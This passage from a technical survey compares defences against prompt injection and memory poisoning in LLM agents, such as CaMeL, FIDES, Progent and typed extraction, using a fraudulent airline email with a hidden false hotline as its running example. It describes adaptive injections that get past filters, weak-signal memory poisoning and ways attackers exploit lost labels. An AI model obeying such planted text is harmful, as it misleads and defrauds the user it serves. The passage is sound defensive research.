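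That zero depends on the researchers' judgement of which attacks matter, and counting memory poisoning would change it. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded some successful attacks, which the researchers excluded after inspecting them. In one type of excluded attack, the assistant created a calendar event with no other participants. The policy permits this because it leaks no information, but the event could bring the attacker's text back in a later session. The researchers' policy also lets an assistant with an untrusted context append text to an existing file if the readers are authorised and the text contains no untrusted link. Under that rule, the assistant could add a false hotline to a notes file.

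The results for FIDES and CaMeL both exclude attacks that change only the text of an answer, such as a planted hotel recommendation or a false hotline number. FIDES does label such text as untrusted, and an application could show that label to the user or block the text.

### When the plan depends on the data

AgentDojo suits systems that plan in advance, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the assistant to revise its plan after reading something, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). *AgentDyn* adds 60 harder tasks involving shopping, GitHub and everyday errands, with an average of 7.1 steps, and combines them with injections to make 560 security tests. Each of the 60 tasks requires replanning and contains at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a notice on a checkout page that the user must log in first.

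CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, with or without an attack. The success rate of attacks against it was also zero.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 0% |

Li, Wen and colleagues attribute CaMeL's score of zero to the program it fixes at the start, which can't adapt to open-ended tasks. They selected only tasks that a fixed plan can't complete, so the result was almost guaranteed and doesn't show that CaMeL would fail on all ordinary requests. They also told the agents to finish without asking for confirmation, so the tests don't measure how many more tasks CaMeL could complete if a user approved blocked steps. Still, the drop from 77% on AgentDojo to zero shows that the AgentDojo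 score depends heavily on tasks that an assistant can plan without looking at the data.

DRIFT, another defence in the comparison, starts from a plan but lets a second component approve changes to it. With GPT-4o, it completed 30.0% of the tasks when there was no attack and allowed 0.83% of the injections. The comparison doesn't include FIDES, which can choose its next step after each tool call but loses trusted status once it reads the instruction it needs.

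The passenger's original request is easy to plan because it names what to save. If she had asked the assistant to "go through my travel emails and remember anything I'll need", what to save would depend on the emails' contents, so the planner could not specify it in advance. CaMeL could have the quarantined model extract useful facts from every email, but the strict memory policy would block saving any of them. Allowing those facts to be saved would let each sender write to her memory.

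### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Narisetty and colleagues argue that confidence in CaMeL, FIDES and similar systems is premature because AgentDojo uses fixed attacks, while an attacker who knows that a defence exists can tailor an injection to it. Defences that rely on the model or on a filter had also done well against fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks then broke twelve of them, most with success rates above 90%.

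They then tried an adaptive attack themselves, but only on Progent, which checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a set of rules. A language model writes those rules and can relax them during the task. The attack was meant to get this model to add the malicious action to the rules by presenting it as a routine step the user had already approved. They used a small agent model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 8 user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments, and ran the study three times.

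| Condition | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, standard attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

Progent's defense worked, but the researchers call this a small test with one weak attack. The attack's polite wording, meant to fool the model that writes the rules, may also have made the agent less likely to obey it.

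*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automated this kind of test. A language model repeatedly rewrites the planted text, using only whether each version succeeded as feedback. PIGuard, a filter that blocked every fixed attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent, let through 28.0% of the rewritten ones. Five defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on that agent, but only Progent did the same against the rewritten attacks. Both studies support the view that rules enforced outside the model are harder to beat than filters.

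The two studies provide little evidence about value tracking. Progent doesn't record where an argument came from, so a rule that permits `save_memory` would have to detect a false hotline from its text. CaMeL and FIDES check the argument's origin, which doesn't change when the email is reworded. An attacker would have a better chance with a mislabelled channel or an overly permissive policy, but neither study tested CaMeL or FIDES for those weaknesses.

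Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user let the content determine the action than when she named the action herself, even if the content supplied the details. For example, "do whatever the airline's email asks" is riskier than "remember the new departure time", which takes only the time from the email.

### Estimating which inputs mattered

CaMeL and FIDES control what a model reads, so developers don't have to work out what influenced it. If a developer keeps an ordinary assistant, which reads the email and the user's request in one context, they have to estimate that influence.

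Siddiqui and colleagues took this approach in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (2024), which shares several authors with FIDES. Costa and colleagues explain that the analysis looks for a smaller set of messages that leads the model to a similar response, then regenerates the response from that set alone. The new response gets only those messages' labels. The user's own message should be enough to produce the note "Prefers aisle seats", so the harness could regenerate the note without the email and save it as trusted.

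Regenerating the note protects its text, because the final version comes from a context that doesn't contain the email. However, the method doesn't protect the decisions made before that point. The email was in the context when the assistant chose to write a note, and it may affect which messages the analysis keeps. Suppose the passenger had said "book an aisle seat this time" and the hidden line in the email led the model to turn this into a standing preference. If her message alone could produce the same note, the method would label the note trusted, even though the assistant would not have saved it without the email.

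RTBAS (Zhong et al., 2025) uses similar ideas to decide which labels a tool call should carry. One version examines attention, which is how heavily a model weights earlier parts of its context, and another asks a language model to judge which parts mattered. When a call would break the policy, RTBAS can ask the user to approve it. Narisetty and colleagues' comparison lists its reported loss of usefulness as about 2%.

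RTBAS loses little utility because it estimates the label. Fixed rules still govern the final check on a tool call, but they will treat a note containing the hotline as trusted if the estimate misses the email's influence on it. An attacker can also aim the planted text at the judging model. RTBAS therefore can't guarantee, as a correctly applied context label can, that text derived from the email never becomes a trusted memory.

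NeuroTaint, which Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) present in *Ghost in the Agent*, looks for influence after the fact. It records everything an agent does and later checks whether untrusted content contributed to a sensitive tool call. The first set of checks compares texts, starting with the cheapest method:

1. When a tool returns untrusted content, NeuroTaint appends a unique code, and it checks whether that code turns up in a later tool call.
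2. It looks for shared sequences of characters, which would catch a copied phone number.
3. It compares the meaning of the two texts using embeddings, which can catch a paraphrase.
4. It repeats the comparison on smaller pieces of the source, so that one planted sentence doesn't get lost in a long page.

If these checks find nothing, NeuroTaint tests for control dependence. It replaces the untrusted content with a neutral placeholder and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the same call. For the seat preference, the answer should be yes, so the note would pass. A note that the assistant saved only because of the hidden line should fail.

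NeuroTaint was tested on 400 scenarios that its developers built across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, untrusted content reached or influenced a sensitive call. About 8% of NeuroTaint's warnings were false (precision 0.921), and it missed about 6.5% of the real flows (recall 0.935). Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.928, against 0.522 for FIDES. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FIDES, because the scenarios measure how well an auditor recognises influence, whereas FIDES is designed to prevent forbidden calls even if that means blocking some harmless ones.

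NeuroTaint does not prevent tainted memory writes. It can identify last week's note in the passenger's assistant as probably coming from the email, but a later session may already have used the note. Its text comparisons could also wrongly flag her own seat preference if the airline's message discussed aisle seats. An administrator could still use it to find suspicious entries in a memory created before any origin rule was in place.

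### Labels that end with the run

Value tracking solves the problem of the seat preference within one session. Under the strict policy, only trusted notes reach memory, so later sessions can load them all as trusted. If a designer relaxes the policy to keep the departure time, that note keeps its untrusted label while the program runs, but an ordinary memory store saves only the text, without the label.

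Cai and colleagues demonstrate the loss with an agent that uses Mem0. On the first day, the agent reads a document containing a financial forecast and stores the forecast. Three days later, in a new session, it retrieves the forecast and copies the figures into a report. FIDES tracks only the second session, where the figures come from memory, and has no record of the document. NeuroTaint can trace the figures to the document because it saves the label with the stored content and restores the label on retrieval.

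Costa and colleagues' formal model does assign such a label to every item in the data store, and a tool that writes to the store updates the label. If a developer connects a memory service that doesn't store these labels, the product no longer matches the model. Narisetty and colleagues also warn that FIDES, as deployed, treats data with a missing label as trusted. The assistant would then treat the fraudster's text as more trustworthy when retrieving it from memory than when first reading it.

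The same thing happens when one agent gives work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), each agent runs its own copy of CaMeL, and the first can put text from a tool into the instructions it writes for the second. The second agent's planner treats those instructions as a trusted request. The paper's solution is an interpreter that keeps labels on data passed between agents and forbids instructions that depend on tool data.

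If the memory store returns a note without its label, CaMeL's planner will read the fraudster's words while writing its next program. If the store keeps the label, the harness can put the departure time in a hidden variable, and the assistant can show it to the passenger without the planner reading it.

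## Extracting typed values for storage

Under a strict memory policy, CaMeL and FIDES save the passenger's seat preference but block the departure time because it comes from the email. Typed extraction can allow the time to be saved by restricting the value's form, so that the email can supply only a time of day.

### Fixing the schema first

The procedure has four steps:

1. Before any model that plans or writes memories reads the email, the planner or the developer writes a schema, which lists the fields to fill and the values each field may take.
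2. The quarantined model reads the email and fills in the fields.
3. Ordinary code checks the answer.
4. A fixed template turns the answer into a memory entry.

For the airline passenger, this might look as follows:

```
schema:
    hour:   integer from 0 to 23
    minute: integer from 0 to 59

booking = the user's booking, from trusted memory
answer  = quarantined_model("New departure time?", email, schema)

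if answer fits schema and booking exists:
    save_memory("Flight " + booking.number + " leaves at "
                + format_time(answer) + ", according to an email")
else:
    save nothing and tell the user
```

Step 2 uses constrained decoding. A language model writes its answer in short pieces called tokens, and before it picks each one, the software running it rules out any token that would break the schema. Even if the hidden line fully controls the quarantined model, the model can return only an hour and a minute.

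The check in step 3 can cover more than the answer's form. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) distinguishes checks of syntax, checks against trusted records, and checks that limit what a value can do. Here, code could compare the new time with the old one and reject an implausible change. It should also build the entry from the two numbers instead of copying the model's answer, so no stray characters get into memory.

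The schema has to come first because the email could influence the choice of fields. If the planner read the email before writing the schema, the hidden line could make it add a text field named "booking hotline". The quarantined model would fill in the fraudster's number, the code would accept it as valid text, and the template would include it in the saved memory. The template's wording has to come first for the same reason.

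The planner can write the schema partway through a session. In FIDES, it supplies one when it queries the quarantined model about a hidden variable, which may be long after the harness fetched the email. Writing it late is safe as long as the planner's context contains none of the email's text.

For an open-ended request, such as "remember anything I'll need from my travel emails", a developer could prepare a general travel schema with fields for the flight, date, time, terminal and gate. The assistant would save those facts from any email but omit any details the developer hadn't anticipated.

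### What an attacker can still convey

If a field has *k* possible values, an attacker who controls the answer can convey at most log₂ *k* bits through it. Each extra bit doubles the number of messages the attacker can choose from.

| Field | Possible values | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of three hotlines already on file | 3 | 1.6 |
| Time of day, in five-minute steps | 288 | 8.2 |
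| Time of day, to the minute | 1,440 | 10.5 |
| Date in the next year and time, to the minute | 525,600 | 19 |
| Ten-digit phone number | 10¹⁰ | 33 |
| 200 printable characters | 95²⁰⁰ | about 1,300 |

The last row assumes the 95 printable characters of plain English text. A fraudster can use about 1,300 bits to write a full instruction, including a phone number and a reason to call it, but 10.5 bits only let him pick a minute of the day.

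Capacity adds up across fields and questions. Saving a departure time and an arrival time gives the sender 21 bits. An assistant that asks enough yes-or-no questions about the same email could reconstruct the hidden line bit by bit, so a designer should limit the total for each source as well as for each field. Repeated emails also add capacity, unless each new time replaces the previous one from the same source. If the quarantined model may also answer "not stated", that counts as one more possible value.

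Numbers also need limits, because an integer of 396 digits can encode any text of 200 printable characters. A later model would have to decode the text before following it, but setting a range in the schema can rule out integers that long.

A free-text field brings the original problem back, because constrained decoding enforces only that the answer is text. The quarantined model can copy the hidden line into the field, and a later session will read it. Fields like "reason for delay" or "other notes" are therefore risky, even if they look harmless in a schema.

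An allow-list is the strictest way to narrow such fields. If the reason for a delay must be "weather", "crew", "technical" or "other", the sender can convey at most 2 bits. A tight format also helps. A gate made of one letter and two digits has 2,600 possible values, or about 11 bits. A length limit on its own is much weaker. A 40-character limit would allow "Call 555-0100 to rebook", which has 23 characters.

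The number of bits in an extracted value measures how much choice the sender has over it, which can be a poor guide to the harm it could do. A single false bit is enough to make the passenger believe that her flight is cancelled.

### Stored instructions and stored falsehoods

Typed extraction can keep a later model from following a planted instruction if its fields are narrow enough, but it may still store a planted falsehood that the model or the user believes. For example, if a fraudster writes a departure time of 16:40 in place of 14:40, every step of the procedure works correctly and the passenger misses her flight.

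*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes "weak-signal" attacks on memory, in which the planted text contains no command to save anything. The agent stores it because it looks like a valid fact, policy or past experience. Defences against prompt injection failed against these attacks in the paper's tests, which used only GPT-OSS-120B. The paper recommends precise rules about what an agent may store. A schema is a strict rule of this kind. It would keep out a planted policy or experience because there is no field for one, but it would still accept a false value for an existing field.

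Untrusted content can also influence a decision without giving an order, which *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls judgment manipulation. Under the paper's proposed standard, an agent's decision should depend only on the task-relevant part of untrusted data. Typed extraction moves an assistant towards this standard because urgent language and fake warnings in the email never reach the planner. However, they can still affect which time the quarantined model picks if the email mentions several. A false departure time is also task-relevant, so an assistant could fully meet the standard and still save it.

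*SMSR* (2026) argues against any clean split between data and instructions in memory. Agents often retrieve records of past interactions and use them as examples of how to behave, so stored data can act as an instruction without being worded as one. This objection is strongest for free-form records of an agent's past actions and weaker for a value such as a time of day, although the template that holds the value still matters. "Always call" followed by a number is an instruction to a later model, whereas "an email gave this number" only records where the number came from.

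### A phone number, a bank account and a name

If the passenger had also asked the assistant to remember the airline's phone number, the schema would need a field for it. The fraudster's hotline would fit that field, since it has the right number of digits and may even have the right country code. The field gives him about 33 bits, and he only needs to set it to his own number.

Code can reject any phone number that isn't on a trusted list, such as the numbers on the airline's own contact page. The email then affects only which of the numbers the harness already has is stored. This protects the user, but it prevents the assistant from doing what was requested, which was to learn a new number from an email.

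A bank account number is more dangerous, because a later session may use it to send money. Many account numbers contain check digits, which catch typing errors but not fraud, since the fraudster's own account number is valid. Code could compare the number with the account the user last paid, but a supplier that has really changed banks would also fail that comparison.

A contact's name is hard to store safely for two reasons. First, names vary too much for an allow-list of all acceptable ones, so the field is close to free text. "Forward all mail to Dan" contains only letters and spaces and would pass many checks meant for names. Second, a genuine name can be paired with false details. An email can attach an airline's name to a fraudster's number, and both fields will still be well typed. If the schema allows only names already in the user's address book, the field can no longer carry an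 instruction, but an email can still supply the wrong contact's name.

### Tests of restricted data types

The best direct evidence that type restrictions protect against instructions in untrusted data comes from agents that act on the data within a single task, not from agents that store it. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025), a quarantined model can pass only four types of value to the planner: integers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. It can return several values in an array, but the array must be short because a long enough series of numbers could encode text. The researchers built three agents this way.

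A shopping agent has to judge products partly by reviews, which anyone can write. The quarantined model scores each review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and how relevant the review is. The planner receives the median scores and the number of reviews. A calendar agent negotiates meeting times by email, and its quarantined model returns only time slots from a fixed list.

The third agent fixes software bugs from public bug reports. Its quarantined model reads the report and returns a bug category and a list of suspicious places in the code. It identifies each file by its number in a list the harness made beforehand, so that no file name is passed as text. A second model, which never sees the report, writes three repair plans. A judge that has seen the report compares them and returns only the number of the best one, which carries at most 1.6 bits of information.

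| Agent and model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, typed values | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, typed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar, GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping and calendar agents showed no measurable drop in performance, because a few numbers or time slots contained what they needed. The bug-fixing agent succeeded about a third less often, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to the schema leaving out the natural-language explanations in bug reports. Memory probably behaves similarly, since departure times and gate numbers fit into fields but an account of why a customer is unhappy does not.

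Each test used one fixed attack text, so the zeros are weak evidence. The stronger argument is that the planner never receives free text from the protected source, but this applies only to channels that go through the quarantined model. The shopping agent still reads the rest of the product page directly, including the seller's description. The calendar agent hides a free-text meeting description from the planner but copies it into the calendar event, where a later session could read it.

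Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading data from their threat model and say that their method doesn't prevent deception. The shopping agent's median offers some protection, since one dishonest review among many barely moves it. But the passenger has only one email about her flight, so her assistant can't use a median this way.

FIDES includes a similar mechanism, which Costa and colleagues call constrained inspection. It adds a data type to each label and orders the types by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no values to choices from a fixed list to text. A yes-or-no answer extracted from an email is still labeled untrusted, but its label also includes the type "bool". A policy may allow a consequential action to depend on that answer because it carries only 1 bit of information from the email.

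In one of their examples, a user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and create the event if there is one. The planner queries the quarantined model for a yes-or-no answer on whether there is a request. If the answer is yes, a second query extracts the details into a hidden variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool. The planner can therefore base its next step on the emails without reading them. Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need it, so the FIDES results don't measure how well constrained decoding works.

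### Releasing a value for one purpose

In the design by Jacob and colleagues, any value that fits the schema can reach the planner. By contrast, Santos-Grueiro's system, Context-to-Execution Integrity (CXI), treats a value proposed by a model as untrusted until trusted code has put it into a standard form, validated it and issued a *typed release*. The release names the value's type and source, the code that checked it and the one field it may fill. For example, a file path taken from an error log may fill the "file path" field of a tool call, but it can't choose the tool or mark a change as approved.

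In the airline email example, a release for "departure time" would let the assistant save the time under that heading. A later session would need a new release to use the same value as the time for a scheduled payment. The harness would have to store the release's scope with the entry, because "14:40" alone doesn't show what the value is for.

Santos-Grueiro compared CXI with a schema alone on 192 cases. The schema blocked every use of the attacker's chosen tool and allowed every legitimate action, but all 192 cases still counted as failures because text that an attacker could write had determined protected fields. With CXI, no cases failed. The result depends on this definition of failure, since the schema alone was enough to prevent hijacked tools but did not guard against harms such as a false bank account.

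In a smaller comparison of 20 attacks, CXI rejected all of them and allowed all six legitimate actions. A version with typed values but no check on individual fields rejected only eight attacks, partly because an attacker could reuse a release meant for another field. In 400 trials with coding agents, CXI admitted no unauthorised action and the agents completed 231 tasks safely. Of the rest, 73 failed because the harness couldn't parse the model's output, 61 because the action lacked authorisation, and 35 because the work was wrong. The evaluation of memory was small, with eight workflows and 16 steps, and CXI blocked nothing legitimate in it.

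These results show that the gate enforced its policy, but not that the policy was right. An audit of the evaluated policies initially found 18 problems, including approvals given in free text and releases that didn't name a destination. Jacob and colleagues likewise needed considerable testing to find a workable schema for the bug-fixing agent. Designers who write a memory schema quickly should expect similar mistakes.

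### Whether a typed value counts as trusted

Researchers disagree about how much to trust a typed value. Zha and Wang let the harness promote candidate memories to a trusted store that later sessions load automatically, if the entries are structured and carry little authority. They accept that these entries can express less than free text. FIDES leaves the decision to the policy, and CXI trusts a value only for its named field.

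PerMIT (Jiang et al.) is stricter. In its "crystallize" operation, the quarantined model writes a summary that fits a schema, but the summary stays untrusted. Code checks that the summary has the declared form and that every stored item it cites exists. If either check fails, the planner receives the same kind of reference as it would for a valid summary, so the failure reveals nothing about the content.

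In their example, a user types in her dentist's phone number, and the agent searches the web for the dentist. One result contains an instruction to forward the user's saved files to a stranger. The agent makes a summary called "dentist notes", which may include that instruction because a schema can still contain text fields. So the planner never reads the summary, and nothing from it can go into an email until the user has confirmed the exact text.

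For narrower types, the disagreement is mostly about whether "trusted" means that a value can't carry an instruction or that its source has the right to decide the value. A flight departure time from a stranger's email meets only the first condition. A harness that stores one true-or-false label can record only one of these meanings, and for a bank account the wrong choice could lose the user money. The FIDES label avoids this problem by recording both the origin and the type. A later session could then read the departure time without much risk of hijacking, while the harness still refused to rebook a flight based on that time alone.

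### The airline email with a typed field

The assistant can now do what the passenger asked. It saves the seat preference from her own message and takes the new time from the email through the two number fields. The hotline stays out of memory because the schema has no field for it.

If the email is genuine, all three outcomes are right. If the fraudster changed the time, memory now contains a false time, and the words "according to an email" are the only sign to a later session that it should check with the airline.

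## Storing tainted memories at a lower trust level

Typed extraction saves only the facts that fit a schema. To keep other information from an email, a harness can write each tainted entry to memory with its integrity label and restrict what the entry may cause later. These restricted entries form a low-integrity tier, which can be a separate store or just labeled entries in a shared one.

The airline passenger's assistant could then save her seat preference, the departure time and even the hotline, marking the last two as tainted. She loses nothing when she makes the request, but the protection has to work each time the assistant later uses a tainted entry.

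### The four-clause policy

Das and colleagues tested a simple policy of this kind alongside the write block. It has four clauses:

1. A session starts untainted. It becomes tainted when the assistant calls a source tool, such as the one that reads the inbox, or retrieves a tainted entry.
2. A tainted session stays tainted until it ends.
3. The harness gives each new entry the session's current label, permanently.
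4. The harness blocks every sending tool while the session is tainted.

The first two clauses describe the flag that a write block uses, except that retrieving a tainted memory now sets it too.

The policy comes with a short proof by contradiction. Suppose an email contains an instruction to forward the passenger's private messages to the fraudster, and the assistant stores that instruction. If the attack works, the harness sends the fraudster one of those messages in some later session.

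- By clause 4, the later session must be untainted when the message goes out.
- The instruction can affect that session only if the harness has retrieved it into the context.
- The assistant stored the instruction after opening the inbox. By clauses 1 and 2, the first session was tainted at that point, so clause 3 gave the entry a tainted label.
- Retrieving the entry taints the later session, by clause 1.

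The later session would have to be both tainted and untainted, which is impossible, so the harness must have blocked the message. The argument doesn't depend on the model or the wording of the email, and it applies to all four memory designs because the harness keeps the labels the same way in each. It also extends to longer chains, because clause 3 taints any note the later session writes about the instruction. In the benchmark, no attack succeeded under this policy in any configuration tested.

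Das and colleagues limit the guarantee to cases where taint spreads completely. The guarantee does not cover an agent that turns tainted content into an untainted entry, or hidden channels through tool arguments. For example, the wording of a search query could leak private data if the designer had not listed the search tool as a sink.

They call their theorem a noninterference result, but it is narrower than Goguen and Meseguer's definition. An outsider's email can still change what a later session does, because retrieving an entry derived from it stops the assistant from sending anything. The clauses also don't restrict deletion, which would need its own rule.

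The theorem doesn't cover the fraudster's hotline, because the assistant can save the number, retrieve it next week and show it to the passenger without using a sending tool.

### How one entry taints a whole session

The main difficulty with a low-integrity tier is that reading from it taints the session just as reading the original email would. Once the harness retrieves the departure time, the session is permanently tainted, even if the passenger has moved on to another subject.

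The harness loads an explicit list in full, so a single tainted entry would stop the assistant from sending email in every later session until someone deleted the entry or raised its trust level. An attacker could cause this with harmless text.

Similarity search delays the problem. As a rough example, suppose one entry in twenty is tainted and the harness retrieves ten at random. The chance of retrieving at least one tainted entry is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. After five turns that each retrieve ten different entries, the chance is about 92%. Real searches select by similarity, so tainted entries would turn up mostly in conversations on related subjects. The passenger's assistant might work normally when she asks about cooking but lose its sending tools whenever she mentions travel.

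Taint also spreads through what the assistant writes to memory. Suppose the user later says she now prefers window seats, in a session that has already retrieved the tainted departure time. Under clause 3, the assistant stores her new preference as a tainted entry, which taints any later session that retrieves it. The tainted share of the store can keep growing unless someone removes tainted entries or raises their trust level.

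### Labels per entry, handles and argument checks

The spread is easiest to limit when the harness saves a memory. It could use AgentKernel's labels for each memory item, or SAFE-Mem's labels for each sentence, to save the window preference as trusted if it can show that the preference came only from her.

Finer labels don't help once the model has read a tainted entry.

The harness can hide the text from the planner behind an *opaque handle*, like a hidden variable in FIDES. The planner might receive only `memory_17` and a note from the harness that it holds a departure time taken from an email. It could then have the entry displayed without tainting the session. The note has to come from a fixed schema or ordinary code, because a note written by a model could contain the attacker's words.

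Handles work well for information that the assistant only has to pass on, but they are less useful when it has to reason about an entry. If the system searches the hidden text, the sender can also influence which handles appear, though this gives him far less control than he would have if the planner read his words.

With argument checks, the planner may instead read tainted entries, but the harness checks the source of each important argument before a sensitive tool call. The assistant could then email the passenger's colleague while the tainted departure time is in its context, if the colleague's address comes from a trusted source.

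These checks protect the arguments of a tool call, but not the decision to make it. A planted entry might lead the assistant to cancel the passenger's flight using the booking number from her own trusted memory, and every argument would pass the checks. Hu and colleagues accept this limit in ClawMMU because a label can't capture how the model reasoned. Their design is stricter about standing permissions, such as one to pay the rent each month. If the model had any untrusted content in its context when it proposed the payment, the harness must get the owner's approval for that payment.

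| Method | What the assistant can still do | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| One label for the session | Read the tainted entry and answer from it | Stop the session from sending, and influence answers |
| Opaque handle | Display the entry and keep its tools | Influence which handles appear |
| Check on each argument | Read the entry and act on trusted values | Influence which action the model chooses, and influence answers |

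### Authority based on origin

TMA-NM decides how much authority an entry has when the harness writes it. Louck distinguishes four origins and three levels of authority:

| Origin | Authority | Airline example |
|---|---|---|
| User | Act | The seat preference, recorded from her own message |
| Trusted tool | Act | A booking lookup that returns only the airline's own data |
| The agent's own notes | Inform | A packing list that the assistant wrote from trusted entries |
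| Untrusted external content | None | The departure time and the hotline |

An entry with authority "none" can still appear in an answer, together with its origin, but it can't on its own justify a consequential action such as a payment, a changed setting or an outgoing message. A note the assistant derives from untrusted content also gets "none", whatever its wording.

Before a consequential action, the harness goes through four steps:

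1. It takes the security-relevant value from the tool call, such as the payee or the recipient.
2. It looks for retrieved entries of untrusted origin that support this value.
3. If there are none, it allows the action.
4. If there are some, it refuses unless independent trusted sources back the value or the user approves the exact action.

Suppose the assistant can send text messages and proposes to text the passenger's booking details to the false hotline. The harness blocks the message because the number comes from an untrusted entry, but it would allow a message to her colleague in the same session. The published procedure checks only for untrusted entries, so the difference between "inform" and "act" doesn't affect it.

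The second step is difficult because the harness has to know which entry the value came from. A supporting study used text matching for this, and Louck acknowledges that an attacker could evade it by disguising the value. A model might also assemble a phone number from fragments in several entries. He suggests solving this with labels that stay attached to each value, as in CaMeL, but TMA-NM doesn't yet fully include them.

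Louck had agents built on eight models make several tool calls in a row, looking up information and then making a payment or sending something. The agents fetched the poisoned value and acted on it in 61.7% of 128 episodes without a defence, and in none with TMA-NM. He also rebuilt four published memory attacks, including the one by Das and colleagues. The attacks succeeded 38.2% of the time against undefended agents and in none of 1,152 attempts against agents using TMA-NM.

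The rule nearly guarantees those zeros when every label is right, so they mainly confirm that the implementation follows the rule. Louck also wrote the decision rules for the rival defences in his benchmark. He based them on published systems, but the comparison doesn't measure those systems.

By design, TMA-NM does not block biased answers, which remained common under it and every other defence tested. The passenger's assistant could refuse to text the hotline and then recommend that she call it.

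### What the machine-checked theorems cover

Louck uses TLA⁺, a language for specifying systems, to build a small formal model of writing, retrieving and acting. A program called a model checker then goes through every state the model can reach to check that no entry of untrusted origin authorises a consequential action, apart from the exceptions for independent sources and user approval.

The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions, and a requirement of two independent sources. It supports three theorems:

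- A gate that decides from an entry's content, or from a derivation record that depends on the content, can fail. The checker found a path in which an agent stores untrusted text, paraphrases it and acts on it.
- If the harness doesn't fix the origin when it writes the entry, the property can fail.
- If the harness does fix the origin and follows TMA-NM's rule, the property holds in all 3,270 reachable states.

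An assistant may hold thousands of memories over hundreds of sessions, so checking three slots isn't enough. Louck therefore ran a second check. It starts from every state that satisfies a stronger condition, including states the system can't reach, and confirms that no single step breaks that condition. He then argued by hand that none of the steps depends on the number of slots or sessions. This makes the result plausible for larger systems, but a computer has not checked the whole argument.

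The theorems assume that every origin label is correct. The model also records which entry an action relied on, so it leaves out the practical problem of tracing a value. Answers aren't consequential actions, so the theorems don't cover them.

### Matching authority to risk

TMA-NM mainly separates consequential actions from everything else. PPMF, the firewall by Xu and colleagues, sets a minimum trust level for each kind of action.

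PPMF stores each memory's text with separate fields for its source, trust level, rewrite history and risks. The language model writes only the text. When the assistant later proposes a tool call, ordinary code works out which memories support it. If the call names a memory, the code uses that one. Otherwise, it compares the web address, account or file in the call with those in the memory records. If several memories match, PPMF uses the lowest trust level among them. If the match is unclear, it considers every memory retrieved for the task.

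PPMF then compares the result with the minimum for that action:

| Kind of action | Minimum trust level | What an unconfirmed airline email can support |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or searching | External | Looking up the saved departure time |
| Opening a saved workflow or account page | User history | Nothing |
| Posting, sending or deleting | User confirmed | Nothing |
| Buying or booking | User confirmed | Nothing |
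| Changing a password or secret | User confirmed | Nothing |

The seat preference is part of the user's history, so it can't authorise a purchase either. The assistant could use it to choose a seat, but the passenger would still have to confirm the booking.

Xu and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of legitimate actions that went through (benign success), and the share that the defence wrongly refused (false blocks). The table gives these percentages in that order. The content filter blocks memories that contain suspicious items such as web addresses or payment terms.

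| Test | Attacks, legitimate cases | No defence | Content filter | PPMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic scenarios | 30, 12 | 93.3 / 100 / 0 | 20.0 / 50.0 / 50.0 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Scenarios with more indirect wording | 30, 12 | 93.3 / 100 / 0 | 93.3 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| AgentDojo tools | 96, 24 | 49.0 / 4.2 / 0 | 28.1 / 0 / 8.3 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Local web server | 20, 5 | 100 / 100 / 0 | 30.0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
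| Local web server, memories by Mistral-7B | 20, 5 | 90.0 / 100 / 0 | 5.0 / 20.0 / 80.0 | 0 / 100 / 0 |

Qwen2.5-14B wrote the memories for the first three tests. In the web server tests, an attack counted only if it changed something on the server, such as posting a review or deleting a file.

The filter's results varied widely because it judged wording, which the models had changed when they summarised the attacks. In a larger test with 1,824 malicious and 1,856 harmless web pages, two text filters let through 60.9% and 68.9% of the attacks, while PPMF stopped them all and allowed every legitimate action.

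PPMF's perfect scores for legitimate actions depend on the test cases, each of which already had the recorded user confirmation that PPMF requires for a risky action. When the researchers applied the same check to memories without reliable provenance, it blocked every attack but also every legitimate action. The scores therefore show that PPMF accepts valid confirmations, but they don't measure how often users would have to give them.

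The rise from 4.2% to 100% on AgentDojo has another cause, because a check that can only refuse actions can't make an assistant more capable. PPMF also used memories written with a different prompt, which presumably preserved details that the legitimate tasks needed.

PPMF also depends on retrieving the right confirmation. In one test, the researchers surrounded the relevant memory with 20 others on similar subjects. 79.4% of legitimate actions went through when the search retrieved 10 memories, and 99.0% went through when it retrieved 20. Most failures occurred because the search missed the confirmed memory. An assistant could therefore ask a passenger again about a departure time she had already approved, even if the memory was labeled correctly.

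### Following derivation through summaries

Assistants often write memories from older memories, so a label may have to pass through several steps. A monthly summary of the passenger's travel plans might draw on the email, and an annual summary might draw on the monthly one. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) proposes a defence that records this ancestry.

Their system, MemLineage, handles an entry as follows:

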